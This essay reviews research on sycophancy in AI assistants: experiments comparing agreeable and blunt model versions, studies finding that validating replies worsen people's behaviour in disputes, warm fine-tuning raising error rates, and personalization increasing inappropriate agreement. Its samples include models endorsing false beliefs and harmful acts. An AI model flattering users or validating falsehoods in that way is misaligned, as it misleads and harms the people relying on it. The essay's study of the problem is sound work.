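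Comparing countries would be a better test. If local expectations of service determined the style, assistants made for countries with different manners should sound different. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do not fit this prediction well because their writing resembles Claude's, though distillation could have given them an American style that their users would not have chosen. Researchers would need to compare the models' replies in Chinese with what Chinese users expect from human staff.

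An experiment could separate the two directions of influence more clearly. Researchers would ask people who have never used a chatbot to rate brisk and warm replies with the same content. They would then randomly assign each person to a brisk or a warm assistant for three months and repeat the ratings. Both groups' ratings should stay much the same if people bring their expectations from elsewhere, but should move towards the style of their assigned assistant if using the product shapes their expectations.

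People who have never used a chatbot are becoming scarce and probably differ from those who have, so a company could run a more practical version of the experiment with new accounts. Companies already compare styles in A/B tests. Here they would have to give one group a brisk assistant and the other a warm one for months, then swap them to see whether people used to the brisk assistant complained that the warm one was servile.

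## Whether people prefer agreeable assistants, and what it costs

The people who protested at GPT-4o's removal and those who complain of servile assistants chose to speak up, so neither group can show what most people prefer. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to an assistant that agrees with them more and others to one that agrees less, then comparing their ratings. In several of these experiments, people favoured the more agreeable version. It is harder to tell whether they liked the agreement or the friendly wording that usually comes with it, and whether a company could offer one without the other.

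### Four versions of one assistant

At Duke University, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The default version had no added instructions. Naveed and Fain made the other three with system prompts:

- They told the "objective" version to put accuracy above agreement, point out flawed reasoning even when nobody asked, and hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. It was also to be respectful, brief and sparing with praise.
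- The "soft" sycophantic version was to begin with agreement, raise any concern gently, and treat pushback as a strong reason to move towards the user's view.
- The "hard" sycophantic version was never to tell users they were wrong, whatever the facts.

Before involving any people, they ran all four on published tests:

| Measure | Objective | Default | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to neutral questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
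| Correct answers after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Replies that accept the user's framing of a problem | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Disputes in which the model clears whichever side is asking | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Kinder feedback once the user claims to like the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

The first two rows use different sets of questions, so scores can only be compared within a row. The four versions did equally well on neutral questions. Their results differed when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, and the hard version ended up with the right answer less than one time in eleven. The prompts barely affected the model's knowledge, but they had a large effect on how easily a user could change its answer by arguing.

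The default version was already sycophantic by some of these measures. In about 95% of comparisons, its feedback became more positive after a user claimed to like a piece of work, slightly more often than with the two versions instructed to please.

In the first of two user studies, 200 people each talked with one version of the assistant about whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated the assistant on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for treating their viewpoint respectfully, and the hard version averaged 4.47. After adjusting for the topic and each person's starting views, the study found that the objective version scored below the default by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. Its ratings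 were still above the midpoint, so people on the whole found it acceptable.

Neither sycophantic version did better than the default. Their adjusted satisfaction scores were 0.12 to 0.17 points lower, a gap small enough to be chance. One explanation is that the default's average satisfaction was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Another is that OpenAI had already trained the model to the point where more agreement earns no more approval. That would fit the view that training on ratings produces the style, since such training increases agreement only while raters reward it. In either case, these results give a company little commercial reason to make its assistant more flattering, though they do give it a reason not to make the assistant much blunter.

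The three policy questions have no correct answers, and the accuracy figures come from separate tests with a simulated user, so the "accuracy-approval gap" in the title does not mean that people knowingly chose wrong answers. No participant saw the objective version catch a mistake that would have harmed them. Someone whose assistant had just stopped them from sending money to the wrong account might rate its bluntness more generously.

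With either version, roughly 37% of discussions changed people's opinions. People lost confidence in their view in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default, but the difference is of borderline significance after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The conversations were short, averaging 3.4 exchanges. Naveed and Fain had meant to require four, but an interface fault let some people stop earlier.

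In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from their version of the assistant, and revised the draft themselves. A newer OpenAI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which version had given the feedback. Average gains ranged from 0.24 points with the hard version to 0.34 with the objective one, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly across versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with nine for the default and seven for the soft version.

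Flattery did no measurable harm here, but almost two-thirds of the writers described their English as advanced, and most people can write a complaint about headphones without much help. Naveed and Fain cite another experiment in which sycophantic help kept novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Agreement probably does more harm the more a person needs correcting. The paper gives ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust only for the policy discussions, so it is unclear whether people who ask for criticism also mind getting it.

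### Agreement in personal disputes

There is stronger evidence of harm where people ask for advice about a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or was thinking of doing. They used three sets of messages:

- In 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, since the published chart labels each model with its distance from the human figure.
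- In 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.
- In 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, seems to be the average of these three results. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the rates count only replies that took a clear side. A typical model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and answered the rest without judging the user's action. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the replies without a judgment in other ways. The models are now old. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and GPT-5 was the newest model in them, according to the study's preprint (Cheng,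 Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and read one reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. This table gives the effect of an agreeing reply compared with a critical one, on seven-point scales:

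| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral wording (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants' letters to the other person in the dispute showed the same effect. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

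People nevertheless rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the model more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

They also seem not to have recognised the agreement as flattery. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants judged the agreeing and critical assistants equally objective. One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. The measured, orderly manner common to the mainstream assistants may therefore make flattery harder to spot. It may also make flattery more effective, because in the second experiment agreement influenced participants more when they saw the adviser as objective.

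People gave higher ratings to replies they believed a person had written, but being told that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference to how far it changed their judgment. A notice saying "this is an AI" would probably not reduce this effect much.

The experiments had no neutral condition, an important limitation that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They tried neutral replies, but readers often took these as approval. For the live chat, the researchers instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The figures therefore compare approval with condemnation and do not show how far either moved people from their original views. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had judged the user to be wrong, but nobody had judged the participants' own disputes, so some people in the agreeing group may have been in the right.

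Given this contrast, the preference for agreement in the live chat looks quite small. People who spent eight rounds with a model told to condemn their behaviour rated its replies less than half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than people whose model was told to approve. Many people will evidently tolerate a lot of criticism from an assistant, at least in a single paid research session.

### Whether people like the warmth or the agreement

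Naveed and Fain changed tone and agreement at the same time, as they point out. Their objective version disagreed more readily and was also told to skip praise and keep replies short, while both sycophantic versions were told to be warm. A simple model shows why this matters:

rating = b₀ + b_W·W + b_A·A + b_WA·W·A

W is 1 for a warm reply and 0 for a plain one, and A is 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that does not. The rating of a plain reply that disagrees is b₀, warmth adds b_W to it, and agreement adds b_A. The term b_WA is how much warmth's effect changes when the reply agrees. Comparing a warm, agreeing assistant with a plain, disagreeing one gives only the sum b_W + b_A + b_WA. If that sum is 0.8 points, warmth could account for 0.7 and agreement for 0.1, or the reverse.

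Cheng and colleagues separated agreement from friendly wording in their first experiment. They had GPT-4o rewrite each agreeing and each critical reply in the voice of a close friend, keeping the content but adding phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". Agreement had large effects, but friendly wording made no significant difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, how good they thought the reply was or whether they would come back. The one exception was that agreement raised trust in the model's integrity less when the wording was friendly. In the formula, b_A was substantial and b_W was close to zero.

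This suggests a company could not undo the harm of sycophancy by making its assistant sound more formal. The evidence is weaker on whether people enjoy warmth, because each participant read only one reply about an imaginary problem. Someone who has talked to an assistant every evening for a year may care much more about its wording, as many of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o did.

There is also some evidence that people slightly prefer less friendly text. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, scored how human a text sounds by using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to compare two probabilities:

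score = log [P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said")]

"Hello!" scores above zero, while a string of computer code scores below it. The researchers applied the score to five large datasets that pair preferred replies with rejected ones. People chose the preferred replies in four of the datasets, and an AI model's ratings determined them in the fifth. On average, the preferred replies sounded less human, less warm and more distant than the rejected ones. The widest gap, in data from the PRISM project, was only about 4%. Greetings seemed to be an exception, since people leaned towards "Hi! How can I help you?" over something like "State your query."

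The rejected replies were often worse in other ways. One model claimed to be 30 years old, and another promised to help with a programming question but didn't answer it. People may therefore have chosen the impersonal replies partly because they were more competent. To test tone more directly, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model to sound less human and asked crowdworkers to compare its replies with the original's on 500 prompts. The workers preferred the less human version for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

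Their comments suggest that people can have strong and opposite tastes even when the overall result is an even split. Some liked the original model because it was "friendly" and "personable", while others found it "too friendly", and one disliked an AI "implying that it's sorry". Others preferred the less human replies because they got to the point. The finding applies only to tone, because the score does not measure agreement. The models in the data are also several generations old.

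In these experiments, wording had little effect on average, while agreement usually made a clear difference. A company that wanted to flatter people less could apparently keep a friendly voice without much effect on approval either way, but only if the model could learn to be friendly without also learning to agree.

### Training a model to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026; final version in *Nature*) is the best-known test of this. The researchers rewrote thousands of chatbot replies to be warmer, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies. They tested the models on general knowledge, popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

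The abstract says the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals. The averages in the paper are mostly towards the bottom of that range or below it:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| A plain question | 7.4 points |
| A question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A question and an expression of admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
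| A question and a false belief about the answer | 11 points |

Even the smallest of these increases matters, because the original models made errors on only 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The average increase on plain questions was about 60% in relative terms. In one of the paper's examples, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and tells them they are right. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives another example in its summary of the study. A warm model said of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

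Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the errors:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training damaged the models' general abilities | Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics | Little change, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on knowledge |
| Training weakened the models' safeguards | Harmful requests | Warm and original models refused at similar rates |
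| Warm replies were shorter and so left things out | Statistical adjustment for length | The increase fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 points |
| Any training on these conversations causes errors | Training three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies | Between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer |

They also instructed three of the models to be warm through a system prompt, instead of retraining them. The accuracy losses were generally smaller and less consistent, but one model's accuracy fell by 14 points when users stated a false belief.

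The cold training is the most persuasive control. If the conversations or the training method had caused the loss of accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too. But the researchers note that the cold rewrites were also more direct and concise, so the two sets differed in more than warmth. The accuracy gap between the warm and cold models may be due as much to directness as to warmth.

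The researchers' definition of warmth is also a difficulty, because it included "validating language" as well as expressions of empathy, informal language and words such as "we". They told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and accuracy of each reply when rewriting it, and checked a sample of 50. Even so, a model trained on thousands of replies that validate the user may learn to validate false beliefs as well as feelings, so the training may have raised A along with W in the formula.

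### Attempts to keep the warmth and lose the errors

In October 2026 another group challenged the Oxford result in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They experimented with ShareGPT, the collection of donated ChatGPT conversations from which Ibrahim and colleagues had taken their training data. Using controls with the same data, they attributed much of the loss of accuracy to "distribution shift" rather than to the warm rewriting. Fine-tuning a model on replies unlike its own can make it less reliable simply by pulling it away from its usual way of answering.

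This is hard to reconcile with the cold training, which used the same conversations and did little damage. The two groups may have got different results because they used different models or tests. Both effects may also be real, with the old replies making a model less accurate and the cold rewriting offsetting this by keeping answers short and direct. Ibrahim and colleagues did not report training a model on the old replies without rewriting them, which would have helped to settle this.

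The newer study also found that training a model to be warm in all tasks improved empathy more consistently, while training it to adapt its tone to the task was better for increasing honesty and reducing sycophancy. Neither approach was best on every task. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward empathy, the model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs. Prompt instructions did not reliably eliminate sycophancy. These results suggest that developers can reduce the conflict between warmth and accuracy by being selective about when the model is warm, but that nobody has yet eliminated it.

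There is no obvious reason it can't be removed. The receptive rewrites that Isley and colleagues collected almost always kept the original verdict, so models can evidently disagree kindly when asked. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of such disagreement, such as responses by skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they leave open whether either would work.

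The difficulty may be that a model that takes on a friendly character also takes on its reluctance to contradict people, as the stock-character view suggests. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested a similar idea in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They described 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters play each one. In character, each model filled in a 40-item questionnaire on how agreeable the character was, then answered 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement.

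In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often, with correlations from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the other four, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had a correlation of −0.48, two had weaker negative correlations, and the smallest agreed with everything whatever character it played. The variation between models suggests that training can weaken the link between agreeableness and agreeing with the user.

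More surprisingly, the characters in the same nine models agreed with users less on average than the default assistant did. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time with no character assigned and 5% across the 275 characters. More than 99% of those characters, and so nearly all the accommodating ones, agreed less often than the default assistant, so their niceness cannot explain why it was so agreeable. In this model at least, agreeing with users seems to be a trait of the default assistant more than of kind characters in general.

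The study is a rough test. The questionnaire asks about avoiding conflict, so a character who scores high on it will agree with people more or less by definition. The messages contained opinions rather than factual errors, so some of the agreement may have been reasonable. The researchers detected agreement by matching keywords. The abstract reports an effect size of 2.33, but the largest in the paper's tables is 1.28. All 13 models are small, and commercial assistants may behave differently.

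### An experiment that would separate them

To find out what people like, researchers would have to vary tone and agreement separately in tasks with checkable answers, such as a household budget or a repair. Each person would use one of four assistants for a few weeks. Two would be warm and two plain. In each pair, one would follow the evidence and the other would follow the user. The participant would start each task with a belief about the answer, and the researchers would choose the tasks so that this belief was correct about half the time:

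| Assistant | When the user is right | When the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, follows the evidence | Agrees kindly | Corrects kindly |
| Plain, follows the evidence | Agrees briefly | Corrects briefly |
| Warm, follows the user | Agrees kindly | Agrees kindly |
| Plain, follows the user | Agrees briefly | Agrees briefly |

This would avoid treating all agreement as sycophancy, since an honest assistant should agree with someone who is right. It would also avoid the problem with the *Science* study's live chat, where nobody knew who was at fault. Before the experiment, independent readers would have to check that the warm replies agreed no more often than the plain ones.

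Participants would rate the assistant twice, once right after the conversation and again after learning the correct answer. If people like agreement only because they take it as a sign that they are right, the assistant that agrees with the user should lose much of its lead in the second rating. If it keeps its lead, they like the agreement for its own sake. The researchers would also record how many tasks people got right and which assistant they chose to keep at the end.

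For companies, the most useful result would be b_WA, calculated for the tasks in which the user is wrong. A negative value would mean that warmth improves the rating of a correction more than the rating of agreement. Companies could then have an honest assistant correct people warmly and win back some of the approval it loses by correcting them. Measuring b_WA would require a large experiment. It is a difference between two differences, so detecting an effect of a given size takes four groups, each twice as large as the groups in a simple two-group comparison, or four times as many participants overall. Naveed and Fain had about 50 people for each version of the assistant.

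The experiment should also run in several countries and in the participants' own languages. Naveed and Fain, like Cheng and colleagues, recruited participants in the United States and worked in English, but directness that seems refreshing in one country may seem insulting in another. The experiment should also last a few weeks, because people may tire of flattery or come to depend on it. Naveed and Fain cite one study of longer use, which found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

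A separate experiment could show whether models can learn warmth by itself. Researchers would fine-tune copies of one current model on the same conversations, in four forms:

1. the original replies, unchanged
2. plain rewrites of the same length
3. warm rewrites that never validate a claim or a decision
4. warm rewrites that do

If all four copies made more errors than the untrained model, the cause would be the old conversations. If only the fourth did, the cause would be validation, and developers could remove it and keep the friendly tone. But if the third copy also made more errors than the first two, warmth itself would be making answers less reliable, and a company would have to decide where a warmer tone is worth the additional errors.

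## Whether one default voice should serve everyone

Some crowdworkers called an assistant "personable," while others called the same model "too friendly." A company can respond to such differences by giving everyone one restrained voice, letting people choose among several, or having the assistant adapt to each person automatically.

Apple is closest to the first position, since Siri AI has a reserved manner and hardly any style settings. Amazon offers a choice of personalities for Alexa+. Anthropic wants Claude to keep the same personality but vary its tone with the setting, which is a limited form of adaptation. OpenAI has tried all three approaches, with a standard voice, a menu of alternatives and a memory that adjusts replies to the user.

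### Simo's case against a single default

In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, published in November 2025, Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, explained why the company was moving away from a single personality for ChatGPT. Companies used to build for a global audience by making a product as universal as possible. Simo thinks this fails for personality, just as it would be odd if human assistants could act in only one way. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users at the time. According to OpenAI's research, some wanted very direct, neutral replies and others wanted empathy and conversation.

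Most people wanted both empathy and directness at different times, but they did not want "split personalities". Simo's ideal is therefore one assistant that is more empathetic about health or relationships and more direct when someone needs a search result or advertising copy. Her essay announced more presets, but this part is an argument for automatic adaptation. If the same person wants sympathy in one chat and a bare answer in the next, a preset that applies to every chat will be wrong for one of them.

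She acknowledges that eight personalities, counting the default, cannot cover all of humanity, but defends the menu because many people prefer a short, guided choice to a long list of settings. For those who want finer control, OpenAI had improved custom instructions, which earlier models tended to stop following as a conversation went on.

Simo also warns against taking this too far. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her. She thinks this would be a bad idea because the best people in our lives listen and adapt but also challenge us. She says OpenAI often debates where to draw this line, but she does not say where it should be.

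One reader replied that an AI should not be compared to a husband. This reader wants consistency from tools and pushback from people, and finds pushback from a model paternalistic when there is work to do. This is a good argument for a restrained default, at least for people who use an assistant as a tool.

### ChatGPT's controls

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced four presets as alternatives to ChatGPT's default: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. With GPT-5.1 that November, it renamed them Cynical, Efficient, Friendly and Nerdy, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. SD Times reported that ChatGPT might also offer to change a user's settings when it detected a preference in conversation.

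OpenAI then added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists in December. Each can be set to "more", "default" or "less", and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* found them on both free and paid accounts. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. By October, the menu had the default, six presets and the four controls, according to Komando's *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (2026).

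Komando recommends choosing Candid and turning all four characteristics down because, she says, ChatGPT's default reply to a plan opens with a compliment, which makes people read the criticism after it too kindly.

Changing the default voice can alter the effect of users' own instructions. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that the model writes more concisely than its predecessors, so OpenAI suggests that people revisit prompts telling it to be concise. Someone who keeps an instruction written for an older model could now get less detail than they wanted.

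Other companies offer different kinds of control:

| Assistant | Ways to change its manner |
|---|---|
| Claude | Concise, explanatory and formal styles, plus custom styles based on a writing sample (introduced in 2024) |
| Gemini | Saved instructions and custom versions called Gems (2024), then automatic use of past chats (2025) |
| Copilot | "Real Talk", a mode meant to challenge the user's assumptions (2025) |
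| Alexa+ | Brief, relaxed, warm and more provocative styles, which users can choose by voice or in the app |

Claude's ready-made styles mostly change length and formality, which fits Anthropic's wish to keep one personality. Real Talk was more ambitious because Microsoft promised it would change how Copilot treats a user's ideas as well as how it words its replies.

### How many people leave the default

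Komando writes that almost nobody she knows has touched ChatGPT's style settings. Caswell (2026), in *3 hidden ChatGPT settings most people never turn on*, says much the same about custom instructions. Neither gives data, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the share of users who change the default.

The nearest public figure is the Nerdy preset's share of ChatGPT's replies, which OpenAI put at 2.5% in its investigation of the goblin habit. There were seven presets at the time, so if all had been equally popular, they would have produced 17.5% of replies. If people who change their settings also sent three times as many messages as other users, they would make up about 6.6% of users. Both assumptions are guesses, and Nerdy may have been far more or less popular than the other presets.

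Even the higher figure would leave about 990 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users with the default, so a company that offers a menu still needs to get the default right. But people who keep a default do not necessarily prefer it. Many will not know that the menu exists, and others will not bother to use it. A company could test whether users prefer the default by starting new users on different presets at random. If nearly everyone kept the preset they were given, keeping the default would be weak evidence of preference.

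Presets can also affect people who never choose one, as the goblins did when they spread from Nerdy to ChatGPT's other styles.

### Too many names, then too few

Most people probably keep the default voice, so OpenAI has to decide many small details of how ChatGPT talks to them, and it often learns about its mistakes from complaints. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name, and OpenAI told the model to use names less often (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*).

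After the release of GPT-6.2 in November, other users complained of the opposite. One reported that ChatGPT had not used their name in six conversations, although it had access to the name. Another got generic pet names instead of the nickname it had saved. In December, OpenAI's Justin Bleuel said the company had "overcorrected" and was rolling out a fix so that ChatGPT would use names naturally again.

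Nobody was harmed, and the company responded quickly, but it could have learned more from a random sample of users than from complaints. A setting to turn the use of names on or off might have worked better still, because users easily notice when an assistant uses their name, and it doesn't affect the quality of advice.

### What a preset changes

A common objection to presets is that they change only the surface. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* describes a small test in which the reviewer told ChatGPT that Christmas was only a few days away, first with the friendliest settings and then with the Professional preset and warmth and enthusiasm turned down. The friendly reply had a Christmas tree emoji and suggested an extra biscuit, while the professional one recommended "one manageable task at a time".

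Yet both versions began with "It really is", suggested having something on in the background, and ended by asking what the user was looking forward to. The professional version also called being organised "a small victory worth enjoying". ChatGPT still reassured someone who had not said anything was wrong, even with warmth turned down.

OpenAI's own samples resemble one another in a similar way. When a user worries because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't answered, the replies in all seven current styles, including the default, treat the silence as no cause for alarm, some more directly than others. Even the Candid preset, which OpenAI recommends for moments when "sugarcoating would get in the way", softens its remark about overthinking with "not a criticism, it's human". Its advice on a presentation ends with "You've got this."

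OpenAI could reply that presets are meant to change tone and not substance. Someone who picks Cynical for fun should get the same facts as someone who picks Friendly, and it would be alarming if that choice changed medical advice. Komando likewise tells readers that the controls affect tone, not accuracy.

Tone instructions are meant to change only tone, but they can affect other parts of a response, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their warm system prompt. OpenAI's help pages give no figures on whether Candid catches more mistakes than Friendly. If it does, people who choose Friendly get worse help without being told. People who choose Candid for a more rigorous critique may get only a blunter one if it catches no more mistakes.

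The TechRadar reviewer liked the combination of warm, enthusiastic and cynical settings enough to consider keeping it, so surface changes can please people. But he uses ChatGPT both to analyze data and to pass the time, and he wanted different personalities for different chats. A preset cannot provide that unless the user keeps changing it.

### What happens when a model knows the user

An assistant can adapt to a person automatically only if it has information about them. Two 2026 studies used invented users to test how such information affects a model's replies.

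Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini. They created 500 user descriptions from randomly chosen traits such as age, education, income and personality. Each model answered the same message with and without a description, and was not told how to use it. GPT-4o mini then compared the two replies.

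This table shows how often it rated the personalised reply higher on each measure, averaged over the nine models. A score of 50% would mean the description made no difference.

| Task | Emotional validation | Hedging and deference | Accepting the user's framing or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the writer | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |
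| Debates | Not reported | Not reported | 70.4% |

Personalised replies were gentler than ordinary ones in both kinds of personal question, but they challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving advice. They conceded more in debates. In the disputes, they blamed the user about as much as ordinary replies did.

Kelley and Riedl think the difference depends on the model's role. An adviser who knows a client can use that knowledge to question how the client sees the problem, while someone debating with a peer may use it to avoid conflict. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. In the advice task, the researchers had removed the background details from each question, so the description gave the model nearly all its information about the user. The model may have challenged people more simply because it had details about them to use. Since the researchers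 assigned the descriptions at random, a reply that traced someone's problem to their personality was not necessarily right.

Very little information produced the effect in debates. In a further test with Qwen3 235B, the user said only that they strongly disagreed. When the description contained only demographic facts, the judge found the personalised reply more open to the user's position 83.5% of the time. When the researchers added neutral text instead, the figure was exactly 50%, so a longer prompt does not explain the result.

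Kelley and Riedl also had two copies of that model argue for ten rounds. The defending copy gave up its position more often as the argument continued. Telling it about its opponent did not make it give in significantly more often, but it did give in more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience. The same happened when the model was supposed to protect a user's long-term goal, such as training without injury, against a more immediate preference, such as for extreme workouts. An assistant that remembers a person's life may be most likely to give in when that person argues from their own experience.

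Greater openness in a debate about biofuels is not necessarily a fault, because reasonable people disagree about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the more worrying case, in which the user says something that the model ought to correct. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model, each tailored to a particular invented user. They then varied what 14 models saw before the message:

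| Context before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A profile of that user | +6.97 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 points |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| A long conversation with a user, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| A long technical conversation only | −1.45 points |
| A profile of a different user | Little change |

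The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This suggests that an assistant can know a good deal about someone without agreeing with them much more.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about profiles unrelated to the message. Kelley and Riedl found that random descriptions changed replies, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that somebody else's profile had little effect. A description of almost anyone may soften a model's tone, but a model may let a mistake pass mainly when the profile fits what the user has just said.

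Models also agreed more with users who seemed less open to disagreement. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately an average of 34.2% of the time when the user showed little openness and 14% when the user showed a lot. An assistant that learns over months that someone dislikes correction could make this worse, though neither study followed a real user over time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test and do not claim to measure how often inappropriate agreement occurs in products.

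They suggest that developers summarise user profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for correction. Leaving them out is difficult, because the assistant has to recognise that a claim may be wrong before it decides whether to look at the profile. A developer could instead have the model assess the claim without the profile, then use the profile only to word the reply. This would keep the profile from influencing the verdict, but could produce bad advice when personal details, such as a medical history, affect the right answer.

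### Matching how a person writes

An assistant could also adapt to how someone writes, without considering who they are. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tried something close to this in *PersonaFactory* while building a set of training conversations. They wrote 12 styles for an assistant's replies, including one like a knowledgeable friend, one that gave compact expert answers, and a gentle one for stressful topics. Every style came with rules against dropping requested details or agreeing with a false premise.

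A model chose a style for each simulated user based on the user's typing habits, familiarity with technology, attitude to AI and opening message. The researchers withheld the user's age, gender, occupation and location so that these could not affect the choice. In a test on 604 conversations, a judge model rated the chosen style a better fit for the user than a random one 60.0% of the time, and the random one better 39.9% of the time.

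This is modest evidence that matching works, but the same model, MiniMax-M2.5, chose the styles and judged the results, so the results may partly reflect its agreement with its own choices. Replies in the matched style also did no better than replies from a model given the user's description but no assigned style (49.7% to 50.1%). A model with some information about its user may not need a set of styles to choose from.

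In a separate test on 1,000 conversations, replies that used both the description and a matched style beat the default by 61% to 39%. They were also much shorter, with a median of 271 words compared with 521 for the default. When Doan and colleagues trained models on such conversations, adjusting for length mostly eliminated or reversed the judge's preference for the adapted versions. Some of the apparent benefit of fitting replies to the individual may have come from a general preference for shorter answers.

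The choice of styles was also lopsided. The friendly and expert styles together covered 43% of conversations, while the gentle style covered 1.5%. If real users have similar preferences, a few well-made styles could suit many of them.

Doan and colleagues trained one model on their conversations and another on the originals, then sent both the same 300 requests in the voices of 12 simulated users. The first model matched users' formality and emoji more closely. More encouragingly, the content of its replies stayed about as stable from user to user as the second model's. The researchers measured content by similarity in meaning, which might miss a single reversed verdict in a long reply, and they did not test for sycophancy. Still, a user's lowercase typing gives a model less reason to agree with them than a description of their beliefs does, so adapting to typing style seems the safer place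 to start.

### Attachment to a chosen voice

An assistant that fits someone well may also be harder to give up. Simo writes that people rarely become attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships or obligations. She gives no figure, but even one in a thousand users would have been 800,000 people at the time.

Another reader of her essay thinks of ChatGPT as something like a friend, "the Hobbes to my Calvin", and says it helped them recover from psychological abuse. It was available at three in the morning, and the reader felt more patient with other people as a result. The reader objects that OpenAI's safety measures often got in the way, and fears that if careful companies refuse to offer such a relationship, less scrupulous ones will.

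The last point is somewhat persuasive because companion apps already exist, but companies could use it to excuse almost any product. One person's account shows that a restrained default disadvantages some users, though not whether most people in that position would see more of their friends or fewer. The disadvantage is easy to overlook because those users would not know what they had missed.

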